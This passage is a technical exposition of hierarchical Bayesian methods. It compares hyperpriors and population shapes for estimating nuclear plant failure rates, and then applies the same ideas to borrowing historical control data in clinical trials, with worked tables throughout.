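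Their main argument is that Hofer's derivation makes two independence assumptions that can both hold only if the hyperparameters φ have no influence on the rates. One part of the derivation uses the standard assumption that the rates are independent given φ. Another part gives the rates a joint density that is a product of separate constant terms, which makes them independent even when φ is unknown.

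The two candidate populations from Kaplan's procedure show why. At a rate of zero, the low-rate population has a density of 10,000 and the high-rate population 1,000, so with equal weights the average is 5,500. If two plants' rates were independent when the population is unknown, their joint density at zero would be 5,500², or 30.25 million. The two-stage model instead averages 10,000² and 1,000², which gives 50.5 million. An average of squares equals the square of the average only when all the values are the same, so the two calculations agree only if both populations assign the same density to every rate.

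Bunea and colleagues add that Hofer's formula would reduce to the one he criticised if he applied the standard assumptions throughout. Their reply seems right about the mathematics, but it does not resolve the numerical complaint of 1997, because the standard formula also has no valid answer when the hyperprior leaves infinite weight on the ridge.

### The German software check

The two programs that Bunea and colleagues compared for the lognormal model gave results that differed more for the gamma model, which shows how much the numerical limits can affect the results. The Delft figures in the table use Pörn's hyperprior, and the rates are in failures per 100,000 hours.

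| Data | Program | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plants, 18 failures in 288,000 hours | Delft | 2.8 | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| | ZEDB | 3.3 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| 6 plants, 4 failures in 54,000 hours | Delft | 3.9 | 14.3 | 33.2 |
| | ZEDB | 12.2 | 17.2 | 34.5 |
| 3 plants, 1 failure in 17,000 hours | Delft | 3.7 | 21.2 | 66.5 |
| | ZEDB | 12.1 | 25.8 | 74.1 |

On the two sparser data sets, the 5th percentiles differ by more than a factor of three. The ZEDB figure for the three plants is especially hard to believe because it is more than twice their pooled rate of 5.9. A single failure cannot justify so much confidence that the plant of interest has a higher rate than the pooled rate.

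For the twelve plants, the Delft grid stopped at α = 1 and β = 5,000 hours, and the ZEDB grid ran to α = 351 and β = 232,219 hours. The peak of the likelihood therefore lay outside the Delft grid but inside the ZEDB grid, which also covered a long stretch of the ridge. The formula for the hyperprior had little effect by comparison. On the Delft grid, the median was 8.1 with the uniform hyperprior, 8.5 with Pörn's and 8.6 with Jeffreys'. An earlier Delft review of the Swedish database had found that plausible choices of grid could change the median and the 95th percentile by a factor of up to 5.

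Bunea and colleagues were milder in the journal version of the study, published in 2005. They described the agreement with ZEDB as good and attributed the differences to step sizes and truncation bounds. But when the posterior is improper, the truncation bounds are part of the statistical model, because there is no correct answer that a finer or wider grid would approach.

Bunea and colleagues preferred the lognormal population, which ZEDB had adopted. For the twelve plants its likelihood has a visible peak, and they argued that any grid enclosing the peak would give practically the same result. This argument overlooks ZEDB's hyperprior, a density proportional to 1/σ². The area under that density is infinite near zero, and the lognormal has its own ridge at σ = 0, where all plants share a rate, so the answer depends on the smallest σ in the grid. For the three plants, the likelihood had no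 visible peak, and the weight was concentrated near σ = 0.

Jeffreys' rule also did not produce a single hyperprior. Bunea and colleagues tried four versions, which apply the rule to different pairs of parameters, such as μ and σ or the mean and the standard deviation. The medians for the twelve plants ranged only from 5.5 to 6.1 per 100,000 hours. For the six plants they were 7.7, 4.8, 2.0 and 4.9, so the choice among supposedly noninformative hyperpriors changed the estimate by a factor of almost four.

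### Why longer records do not remove the hyperprior

Longer operation eventually removes the ridge, once the data clearly show that the plants have different failure rates. The hyperprior still influences the results because the number of plants stays the same.

To see how much influence the hyperprior still has, suppose the analyst knows the rates of n plants exactly, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. With a lognormal population and a flat hyperprior on μ, the logarithm of a new plant's rate follows a Student's t distribution. It has n − 2 degrees of freedom if the hyperprior on σ is uniform, and n if that hyperprior is proportional to 1/σ². The table gives the 95th percentile of the new plant's rate as a multiple of its median.

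| Plants with exactly known rates | Uniform in σ | Proportional to 1/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

With ten plants, the two hyperpriors differ by 30% in the upper tail. Another century of operation at the same plants would not change that gap, which only more plants can close. The estimates for the ten plants no longer depend on the hyperprior because their own records determine them, but the estimate for a plant that has just started up still does.

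The Dirichlet model of Bunea and colleagues was partly an attempt to avoid this. The model divides the range of rates into cells, and its hyperprior acts like one imaginary plant in each cell. They recommend no more than about four cells for 10 to 15 plants, so that the data will make the hyperprior "forgotten". That is optimistic, because with four cells and twelve plants whose rates are known exactly, the imaginary plants still make up 4 of the 16 plants, and a cell that contains no real plant keeps a probability of 1/16. Using fewer cells would reduce this share but describe the population more crudely.

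### Later advice on the spread between units

In a 2006 paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman examined hyperpriors for the spread between units and recommended a uniform distribution with finite bounds. Kelly and Atwood follow this recommendation. The reason for this choice is easiest to see when all the hyperpriors are written in terms of spread, which is v for a gamma population and σ for a lognormal one.

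| Hyperprior | Density as the spread approaches zero | Weight near zero spread |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in α and β | 1/v⁵ | Infinite |
| Hora and Iman | 1/v² | Infinite |
| ZEDB, lognormal version | 1/σ² | Infinite |
| Pörn | 1/v | Infinite |
| Uniform in v or σ | Constant | Finite |

Making an improper hyperprior technically proper does not ensure that the chains converge. Kelly and Atwood analysed losses of off-site power in 23 sources of data, using gamma(0.0001, 0.0001) hyperpriors for α and β. Two chains still disagreed after more than a million cycles. The posterior correlation between α and β was 0.98, so the chains were moving along the narrow ridge. When they put the same hyperpriors on the population mean and the coefficient of variation instead, the chains appeared to converge within a few thousand cycles. The resulting population had a mean of 0.09 losses a year and a 90% interval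 from 0.02 to 0.20, the same as with empirical Bayes.

The match is less reassuring than it looks. By Kelly and Atwood's figures, 95% of this hyperprior lies below about 10⁻²²⁰. As a prior for the coefficient of variation, it expresses near certainty that all 23 sources have the same rate. The 29 events in 332 years are only slightly more scattered than chance would produce, which is far too little evidence to overturn that belief. An exact calculation would therefore have given nearly the common-rate answer, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.12. The chains started near the empirical Bayes values and probably spent too little time in the region that holds nearly all the posterior probability.

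Their lognormal analysis of the same data is a better guide. It uses a uniform hyperprior for σ between 0 and 5, and gives a mean of 0.10 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The range for σ is easy to interpret. At σ = 1.4, the 95th percentile of the population is 100 times the 5th, so an upper limit of 5 excludes almost no realistic values. Kelly and Atwood also advise plotting the posterior for σ to check that the upper limit has not truncated it, and they warn against using the data to choose the limits.

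They show the problem with ignoring this using failure rates of digital control equipment, which varied enormously between sources. An earlier analysis had used the data to restrict σ to between 1 and 3.5, and the upper limit cut off the posterior. Widening the range to between 0 and 5, with a flat hyperprior on μ, raised the population mean from 0.29 to 1.1. The median stayed at 0.007 and the 95th percentile rose only from 0.49 to 0.55, so the new mean was twice the 95th percentile.

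The mean of a lognormal is e^(σ²/2) times its median, a factor of 90 at σ = 3 and 457 at σ = 3.5. At σ = 5 the factor is about 270,000, so populations that wide can dominate the average even if their posterior probability is tiny. The mean would grow without bound as the upper limit on σ was raised, because the likelihood falls only as a power of σ while the factor grows much faster. With so much variability, an analyst who needs a mean for a risk assessment has to justify the upper limit from engineering knowledge, because it can't be determined from the data.

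## How the assumed shape of the population changes the tails

Analysts have mostly chosen between gamma and lognormal populations for convenience. The gamma makes the arithmetic easy, and the lognormal suits rates that range over several powers of ten. But even with the same mean and variance, the two can differ by a factor of several hundred in the probability of a plant having an extreme failure rate.

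### Two curves with the same mean and variance

Suppose we measure failure rates in multiples of the population mean, so the mean m is 1, and let the variance v be 4. A gamma distribution with this mean and variance has α = m²/v = 0.25 and β = m/v = 0.25. A lognormal has σ² = ln(1 + v/m²) = ln 5 = 1.61 and μ = −σ²/2 = −0.80.

| | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.000017 | 0.055 |
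| Median | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 95th percentile | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 99th percentile | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Chance of a rate above 20 | 0.049% | 0.14% |
| Chance of a rate above 50 | 0.000015% | 0.010% |

A rate above 20 times the mean is about three times as likely under the lognormal as under the gamma, and a rate above 50 times the mean is nearly 700 times as likely. At high rates, the gamma density falls roughly as e^(−βλ), while the lognormal density falls more slowly, as e^(−(ln λ)²/2σ²) apart from a factor of 1/λ, so the ratio of the lognormal density to the gamma density grows without limit.

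The gamma has the higher 95th and 99th percentiles, but its tail probability is lower beyond about 12 times the mean. An analyst who compared only these commonly reported percentiles would therefore wrongly conclude that the gamma also has the heavier far tail.

### The spike near zero

The gamma is more extreme at the low end, where its 5th percentile is about 3,000 times lower than the lognormal's. A gamma whose standard deviation is twice its mean must have α = 0.25, and whenever α is below 1, the density rises to infinity at zero. An analyst who chooses this gamma to allow for some very high failure rates therefore also assumes that many plants almost never fail.

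A beta population has the same fault when its first parameter is small. For the handbook's sparse data on auxiliary feedwater systems, the fitted beta has a first parameter a of 0.137. A second parameter b of about 45 gives the observed average of 0.0030 failures per demand. For very small t,

P(p < t) ≈ (bt)^a / Γ(a + 1)

Setting this to 0.05 gives bt = (0.05 × 0.937)^(1/0.137) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a 5th percentile of about 4 × 10⁻¹². This is one failure in more than 200 billion demands, which is implausibly low for a system of pumps and valves.

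Updating does not remove the problem for plants with no failures, because their first parameter stays at 0.137. After 30 demands without a failure, which is close to the fleet's average exposure, the 5th percentile is still about 3 × 10⁻¹². A single failure would raise it to about 10⁻³, several hundred million times higher.

Atwood and colleagues called the lower bound unrealistic and refitted the data with a logistic-normal population, in which ln[p/(1 − p)] follows a normal distribution. For small probabilities this distribution is almost lognormal, and its density falls to zero at p = 0. A logistic-normal with the same mean and variance as the beta has a 5th percentile of about 1 in 10,000. With about 30 demands per plant, the data can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 200 billion, so the new bound also comes from the assumed shape, although that shape is more believable.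 The posterior mean for a plant with 30 failure-free demands changes much less, from 0.0018 to 0.0022.

### The Dirichlet model

Bunea and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a curve. Their Dirichlet model divides the range of failure rates into k cells and gives cell j an unknown probability θⱼ. Within each cell, they spread the probability evenly. The population is then a histogram, and the hyperprior is a Dirichlet distribution over the heights of its bars:

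p(θ₁, …, θₖ) ∝ θ₁^(a₁−1) × … × θₖ^(aₖ−1)

If the analyst could see which cell each plant's rate fell in, they would update aⱼ just by adding the number of plants in cell j, which is why the parameters are called equivalent observations. Bunea and colleagues set them all to 1, which makes every set of cell probabilities equally likely at the start.

In practice the analyst sees counts instead of rates. Let Aᵢⱼ be the average Poisson probability of plant i's count over cell j. The calculation considers every way of assigning the other plants to cells. The weight of cell j for plant 0 is

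Wⱼ = Σ A₁,c₁ × … × Aₙ,cₙ × r₁! × … × rₖ!

where plant i is in cell cᵢ, and r₁ to rₖ count the plants in each cell, with plant 0 placed in cell j. The factorials come from integrating the Dirichlet distribution exactly. They favour assignments that put plants in the same cell, and this is how the other plants influence plant 0. With ten other plants and four cells, the sum has about a million terms, but it needs no numerical integration.

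In an example with two cells, one covers failure rates from 0 to 10 per 100,000 hours and the other covers rates from 10 to 100. The plant of interest and one other plant have each run 10,000 hours without a failure.

- The other plant's record has an average probability of 0.632 in the low cell and 0.041 in the high cell.
- The weights for plant 0 are 0.632 × 2 + 0.041 × 1 = 1.305 for the low cell and 0.632 × 1 + 0.041 × 2 = 0.714 for the high cell, so the low cell starts with a probability of 65%.
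- Plant 0's own clean record raises this to 97%.
- The mean rate is 4.2 within the low cell and 20 within the high cell, and the posterior mean is 4.7 failures per 100,000 hours.

Moving the boundary between the cells from 10 to 5 lowers the answer to 2.8, and moving it to 20 raises it to 7.3. No amount of data from other plants can correct the boundary, because the hyperprior covers only the cell probabilities. Bunea and colleagues acknowledge that results are somewhat sensitive to the number of cells and their end points. They recommend choosing end points so that, before seeing any data, the analyst expects the same number of plants in each cell. But for one of their German data sets, they chose the cells to bound the observed rates.

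### Four methods on the German data

The next table compares the Dirichlet model with ZEDB's gamma and lognormal results and with Vaurio's moment method for the plant of interest in each of the three German data sets. Rates are in failures per 100,000 hours.

| Data | Method | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plants, 18 failures in 288,000 hours | Gamma | 3.3 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
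| | Lognormal | 2.0 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| | Vaurio | 1.8 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| | Dirichlet | 1.1 | 7.8 | 23.4 |
| 6 plants, 4 failures in 54,000 hours | Gamma | 12.2 | 17.2 | 34.5 |
| | Lognormal | 2.5 | 7.7 | 20.6 |
| | Vaurio | 3.3 | 11.4 | 27.4 |
| | Dirichlet | 7.5 | 21.3 | 43.2 |
| 3 plants, 1 failure in 17,000 hours | Gamma | 12.1 | 25.8 | 74.1 |
| | Lognormal | 1.1 | 6.2 | 34.0 |
| | Vaurio | 2.8 | 21.9 | 76.4 |
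| | Dirichlet | 14.5 | 47.5 | 92.5 |

For the twelve plants, the medians lie within about a third of each other. For the three plants, the gamma and lognormal results differ by a factor of eleven at the 5th percentile and by a factor of about two at the 95th.

Most of the elevenfold gap is not due to the assumed shape. When Bunea and colleagues ran both models with their own software, the 5th percentiles for the three plants were 3.7 and 2.4, a factor of 1.5 apart. ZEDB's gamma figure depends heavily on where its hyperparameter grid stopped. The medians differed by a factor of three in Bunea and colleagues' runs and four in ZEDB's, but shape may not explain all of that difference because the two models also use different hyperpriors. ZEDB's lognormal hyperprior gives more weight to populations with little spread, which helps explain why the lognormal median is close to the three plants' pooled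 rate of 5.9.

The Dirichlet results are the highest at the median and the 95th percentile in all three data sets, and Bunea and colleagues describe them as a bit more conservative. This seems to be because the model spreads probability evenly within wide cells. In the six-plant data, the plant of interest had 2 failures in 12,000 hours, a raw rate of 16.7, and the pooled rate is 7.4. Partial pooling should give an estimate between the two, but the Dirichlet mean is 23.1. One cell runs from 5 to 50, and an even spread puts half of its probability above 27.5. Leaving out the other five plants changes the mean only to 23.2, so the model hardly pools here. Although the model avoids a smooth formula, filling the cells evenly is also a rather strong assumption about shape.

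### Estimates that depend on the shape and estimates that do not

A fairer test changes the shape of the distribution while holding its mean and variance fixed. Lin and Johnson (2016) did this in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* because two programs that nuclear risk analysts use gave different answers from the same inputs. RISKMAN updates a lognormal prior on a grid, while CAFTA first replaces the lognormal with a gamma that has the same mean and variance.

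The test prior has a mean of 1 failure per 100,000 hours, and the middle 90% of the lognormal runs from 0.038 to 3.8. The table gives posterior means per 100,000 hours. The last row shows the results for the same two priors when the record has many failures.

| Record | Raw rate | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 100,000 hours | 0 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0 failures in 1,000,000 hours | 0 | 0.016 | 0.091 |
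| 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 failures in 1,000,000 hours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 20 failures in 1,000,000 hours | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

With 20 failures, the estimates differ by only 3%, because the unit's record influences them more than either curve does. Without failures, the gap widens as the hours accumulate. The record rules out high rates but gives little information about how low the rate is, so the gamma's spike near zero pulls its estimate down. In one of Lin and Johnson's practical cases, a gas turbine had run for 493 hours without failing. The lognormal gave a mean rate of 125 failures per 100,000 hours, and the gamma gave 26.

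The two priors have different shapes, so dividing the lognormal into finer bins would not make the columns in the table agree. Lin and Johnson attribute such gaps to numerical errors in binning the lognormal and in converting it to a gamma. Binning does distort their results for the longest records. Their lowest bin is at 0.0035 per 100,000 hours, so zero, one and two failures in a billion hours all give that mean.

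The choice of population shape matters most for a new unit. The unit has no record of its own to correct the assumed curve, so differences in the far tail carry over in full to its predictive distribution. Common practice can hide these differences. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) still supplies beta and gamma distributions to the NRC's standard risk models in its data update for 2006 to 2020. An analyst who fits a lognormal population and then converts it for such a model loses most of the far tail.

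### Checking a shape against the data

A posterior predictive check asks whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. To check the upper tail of a population, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Draw the hyperparameters and each unit's failure rate from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new count for each unit from its rate and exposure.
3. Record the largest simulated count.
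4. Repeat many times, and find how often the largest simulated count is at least as high as the real one.

With the fitted gamma(0.955, 15,280) as the population for the twelve German plants, 33% of simulated fleets have a plant with seven or more failures. The gamma appears to pass this check, but the check uses one plant's seven observed failures twice. Those failures have already raised the plant's posterior rate to about 20 per 100,000 hours, which also raises its simulated counts.

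In *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) measured how much this weakens the check. They simulated units whose true means came from a skewed population, fitted a normal population, and counted how often each check rejected the normal at the 5% level. Each unit had eight observations with a variance of 4, and the checks used the largest sample mean.

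| True population, ten units | Ordinary posterior check | New units from the fitted population | Partial posterior check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Gumbel (a skewed distribution used for extremes) | 0% | 7% | 31% |
| Lognormal | 0% | 6% | 42% |

The partial posterior check, which they recommend, divides the likelihood by the probability density of the largest sample mean to remove the information in that value before fitting. Even so, it fails to detect the lognormal more than half the time with ten units, and detects it only 22% of the time with five. These conditions were also favourable for telling shapes apart, because a lognormal differs from a normal far more than it does from a gamma, and each unit's mean had a standard error of only 0.7, compared with a standard deviation of 2.2 for the lognormal population.

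In a published reply, *Comment* (2007), Gelman objected that the ordinary check keeps the wrong things fixed. He argued that to test the assumed population, an analyst should keep the hyperparameters but draw new units from that population. Bayarri and Castellanos's second method does nearly this, but uses point estimates of the hyperparameters. *Mixed predictive replication for hierarchical models*, in the manual for the statistical program Stan, describes Gelman's approach. For the German plants, this approach gives 30%, hardly different from 33%.

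Gelman also rejects the aim of catching false models at a fixed rate, because every model is wrong in some respect. He prefers graphs that show where the simulated and real data differ. Such graphs are a sensible way to find a misfit, but redrawing the units adds little power when there are only ten. Bayarri and Castellanos found that their version of this check rejects a correct model less often than the nominal 5%. Detection rates of 6% and 7% therefore show some power, but the check still misses more than nine in ten skewed populations. Averaging over the hyperparameters instead of fixing them would normally widen the predictions further.

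Leaving out the suspect unit avoids the double use of the data. In the outlier tests, this lowered the figure for the German plants from 30% to 0.6%. Bayarri and Castellanos report a similar contrast for deaths after open-heart surgery on infants at twelve English hospitals. With a beta population, the ordinary check on the highest death rate gives a reassuring 0.23, while the partial posterior check gives 0.00. A check that predicts each hospital from the other eleven gives 0.00 for Bristol and at least 0.17 for every other hospital. Twelve hospitals were enough to expose one extreme exception, but the result does not show whether the population has a heavy tail or Bristol belonged to a different population.

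*Population Predictive Checks* (2019) goes further and compares the model's predictions with a separate data set. It proves that this removes the bias from using data twice. For a population of plants, the separate data would have to come from other plants, and a fleet of ten has few that can be left out of the fit.

### What ten units can reveal

Several shapes may pass a check, so passing does not single one out. In an example from *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), the data come from a mixture of three normal distributions, but a fitted mixture of four reproduces them as well as a fitted mixture of three. The paper proposes testing whether data simulated from one fitted model would pass the other model's check. If data from a fitted gamma population pass the check for a lognormal, that check cannot distinguish the two.

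Even ten exactly known failure rates would provide little evidence about the population's shape. Suppose the true population is gamma(1, 16,000), with a mean of 6.25 failures per 100,000 hours. The lognormal that is hardest to distinguish from it, on average, has a median of 3.5 failures per 100,000 hours and a σ of 1.28. Each known rate adds an average of 0.09 to the log likelihood ratio in favour of the gamma. Ten rates therefore add 0.9, or odds of only about 2.5 to 1, while a hundred would typically give odds of several thousand to 1.

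The two populations nevertheless give very different answers about a new plant.

| Failures per 100,000 hours | Gamma | Closest lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean after 7 failures in 24,000 hours | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| 95th percentile for a new plant | 18.7 | 28.9 |
| Chance that a new plant's rate exceeds 62.5 | 0.0045% | 1.2% |

With data from ten units, an analyst can estimate roughly where the middle of the population lies and whether rates vary by a factor of two or a hundred, but not how often a rate above 62.5 occurs. Under the lognormal, only about one unit in 80 has a rate that high.

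One response is to average over shapes, weighting them by the data as Kaplan's procedure weights candidate populations. With equal prior weights and odds of 2.5 to 1 for the gamma, the chance of a rate above 62.5 is

5/7 × 0.0045% + 2/7 × 1.2% = 0.35%

Nearly all of this comes from the less probable shape, so the result depends on the lognormal's prior weight and on whether the analyst also included a shape with an even heavier tail, such as the log-Student-t. The hyperpriors must also be proper, because an improper one leaves the relative weights of the shapes undefined.

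Averaging the results across shapes is reasonable when a risk assessment needs a single number, but the average doesn't show how little the data contributed to it. The analyst should therefore report the results for each shape as well. A range from 20 to 24 for the plant with seven failures would seldom change a decision, but a chance between 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 80 for a new plant might change one. Narrowing that second range would take data from many more plants or engineering knowledge of what limits the failure rate.

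## Borrowing from historical controls in clinical trials, 1976 to 2026

Clinical statisticians use the predictive distribution for a new unit to plan and analyse trials. Here the unit is a trial, its exposure is the number of patients, and the rate is the fraction of control patients who respond. Control patients receive a placebo or the standard treatment, so investigators can tell what a new drug adds. Often earlier trials have given the same control treatment to hundreds of people. If their results can stand in for some of the new controls, fewer patients need to receive a placebo and the trial finishes sooner. For a rare disease, there may be too few patients to run a large enough trial without this borrowing.

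Borrowing is risky because past patients may differ from new ones in ways nobody recorded. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) gives the example of patients who come for treatment earlier than they used to. They do better than past patients whatever drug they receive, which makes the new drug look better than it is. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, preferred to use past results as a check on randomized trials. They argued that if the randomized controls did much worse than earlier patients, an apparent benefit of the new drug was probably a fluke.

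### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions that historical controls should meet:

1. They received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the new controls will receive.
2. They took part in a recent study with the same rules on who could enter.
3. The investigators evaluated the treatment in the same way.
4. Important patient characteristics, such as age and stage of disease, had a similar distribution.
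5. The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that the two groups should have different results.

Even then, Pocock allowed for a difference between the old and new control rates instead of simply adding the old patients to the new ones. He gave that difference a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that the analyst had to choose.

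Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, observe that real data only occasionally meet Pocock's conditions exactly. They examine a comparison involving cetuximab, a drug for advanced colorectal cancer. All 329 patients in its main trial, at 11 European centres, received cetuximab, so the trial could not compare the drug with standard care. Other researchers later collected the records of 66 patients who had received standard care at the three largest centres. The groups were well matched on location, but the researchers did not publish the characteristics of the 66 patients, and they had data on survival but not on tumour response, the trial's main outcome. Hatswell and colleagues replace Pocock's pass-or-fail conditions with questions about how the studies differ, and use the answers to guide the choice of statistical method.

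### Power priors

The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, discounts each old patient by the same factor. If y₀ of n₀ historical controls responded, the prior for the new control rate p is

prior(p) ∝ [p^y₀ (1 − p)^(n₀ − y₀)]^δ × initial prior(p)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0 the analyst ignores the old data, and with δ = 1 an old patient counts as much as a new one. For a beta(a, b) initial prior, the result is beta(a + δy₀, b + δ(n₀ − y₀)). If 100 of 500 historical controls responded, a power of 0.1 turns them into 10 responders among 50 patients.

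The arithmetic is easy, but the method includes no rule for choosing δ. A fixed δ also discounts the old data by the same amount whether or not the new controls resemble them.

### The meta-analytic-predictive prior

The meta-analytic-predictive prior, which Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2010, takes the discount from the differences between past trials. It starts with a hierarchical model of their control groups:

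yᵢ ~ binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ), with θᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] ~ normal(μ, τ²)

The quantity θ is the logit of the rate, and τ measures how much the trials differ. The prior for the new trial is the predictive distribution

prior(θ_new) = ∫∫ normal(θ_new | μ, τ²) p(μ, τ | y₁, …, yₖ) dμ dτ

This is Kaplan's averaged curve with a logistic-normal population, and it relies on the same judgement. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) stresses that the analyst must first examine the past trials with clinicians to check that they and the new trial are exchangeable. Analysts usually compute the integral by random sampling, then approximate the result with a mixture of a few beta distributions so that updating needs only addition.

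### How many patients the past is worth

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains how to express the strength of such a prior as an effective sample size. A beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts like data from *a* responders and *b* non-responders, so its effective sample size is *a* + *b* patients. For other priors, the analyst can calculate how many patients would give an estimate with the same variance.

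Suppose five past trials were so large that their control rates are known exactly. The rates centre on 20%, and their logits have a standard deviation τ of 0.3, so that most trials of this kind would have control rates between 12% and 31%. The new trial's logit differs from μ with variance τ², and the average of five trials estimates μ with variance τ²/5. The predictive variance is therefore

0.3² × (1 + 1/5) = 0.108

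The logit of a rate estimated from n patients has a variance of about 1/[np(1 − p)], which is 1/(0.16n) at a rate of 20%. Setting this equal to 0.108 gives

n = 1/(0.16 × 0.108) = 58 patients

Even if each past trial had enrolled a million people, the trials together would be worth no more than 58 patients. With 100 controls in each, the 500 patients would be worth 52. The next table varies τ and the number of past trials, again assuming unlimited patients in each.

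| Standard deviation between trials (τ) | Five past trials | Unlimited past trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 521 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 6 |

The limit also shows why no single value of δ suits every data set. With one past trial of 100 controls and τ = 0.3, a power of δ = 0.26 matches the hierarchical model, so the controls count as 26 patients. If the trial had 1,000 controls, the matching power would be 0.034 and they would count as 34 patients, but keeping the power at 0.26 would count them as 260.

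These figures assume that the analyst knows τ, but five trials are too few to estimate it well. Suppose instead that 0.3 is only the standard deviation of the five observed logits, and the hyperprior for τ is uniform. The predictive distribution becomes a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and its long tails raise the variance fourfold, which cuts the effective sample size to 14. But measuring information by the curvature at the distribution's peak still gives 58. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) averages the curvature over the whole prior, which gives about 29 here. The advantage of that measure is that adding N patients raises the expected effective sample size by exactly N. A sponsor that reports an effective sample size should therefore say which definition it used.

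### A trial with six placebo patients

Baeten and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2013) used this kind of prior in a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given a placebo to more than 500 patients with the disease. The resulting prior for the placebo response rate was beta(11, 32), with a mean of 26% and an effective sample size of 43. The prior allowed the investigators to assign 24 patients to secukinumab and only six to placebo.

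In the analysis, one of the six placebo patients and 14 of the 23 secukinumab patients responded. The posterior for placebo is beta(12, 37), with a mean of 24%. The investigators used a weak beta(0.5, 1) prior for secukinumab, which gives a posterior of beta(14.5, 10), with a mean of 59%. They reported a 99.8% probability that secukinumab was better. If they had used the weak prior for placebo too, the posterior standard deviation of the placebo response rate would have been 14 percentage points instead of 6.

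Most of the information about placebo came from people outside the trial. If the six new placebo patients had been unusual, their results would have been too few to show it clearly, and they would have had little influence on an estimate whose prior was worth 43 patients.

### A robust prior with a vague component

Schmidli and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014. They mix the meta-analytic-predictive prior with a vague distribution, much as a mixture population allows for an outlying plant:

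robust prior(p) = (1 − w) × meta-analytic-predictive prior(p) + w × beta(1, 1)

The weight w is the analyst's probability that the new trial does not belong with the old ones. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) sets w to 0.1 in its simulations. Data from the new controls then update the weight by Bayes' theorem, so the prior based on the old trials has less influence when the new controls differ from it.

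With w = 0.2, the six placebo patients in the secukinumab trial would have had the following effect.

| Responders among six placebo patients | Final weight on the history | Estimate with beta(11, 32) alone | Estimate with the robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 24% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 29% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 31% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 33% | 67% |

The observed result raises the weight on the historical data from 0.80 to 0.90. The weight falls only with four or more responders, even though three of six is already double the historical rate.

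The weight also reacts slowly in a pre-clinical example from *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026). The main component of the prior is beta(23.2, 411.6), with a mean of 5.3%. The weight on the historical data still rises slightly with six findings in the new control group and starts to fall at seven.

### When old and new controls disagree

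Suppose historical data equivalent to 60 patients give a control rate of 20%. The new trial has 60 controls and 120 treated patients, and it counts as a success if the posterior probability that the drug is better exceeds 97.5%. The drug has no effect, but the response rate among today's patients may no longer be 20%. The table shows by how many percentage points borrowing overestimates the drug's effect, and how often the trial wrongly counts as a success (the false-positive rate). The robust prior has w = 0.2 and a vague component equivalent to one patient. For simplicity, the calculation treats estimated rates as normally distributed, with the spread they would have if the true rate were 20%. Without borrowing, the false-positive rate would be 2.5% in every row.

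| True rate in both groups | Overestimate, full borrowing | Overestimate, robust | False positives, full borrowing | False positives, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 5.0 | 3.9 | 13% | 9.5% |
| 35% | 7.5 | 4.4 | 28% | 13% |
| 40% | 10.0 | 3.5 | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 15.0 | 1.0 | 86% | 3.9% |

The robust prior protects well against a large conflict, which is detectable in the new control data. It helps much less against a drift of 5 or 10 points, which is hard to distinguish reliably from chance with only 60 patients. Its false-positive rate peaks at about five times the nominal level, when the drift is large enough to bias the result but too small to be obvious. Published simulations broadly agree. Hatswell and colleagues report that, of the common approaches, meta-analytic methods appear to reduce bias the most, but no method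 is guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate at its nominal level.

Drift in the other direction makes a good drug look worse. If the drug adds 15 points to a control rate of 20%, the trial succeeds 66% of the time without borrowing and 86% of the time with full borrowing. If the control rate has fallen to 10%, the trial succeeds only 49% of the time with full borrowing.

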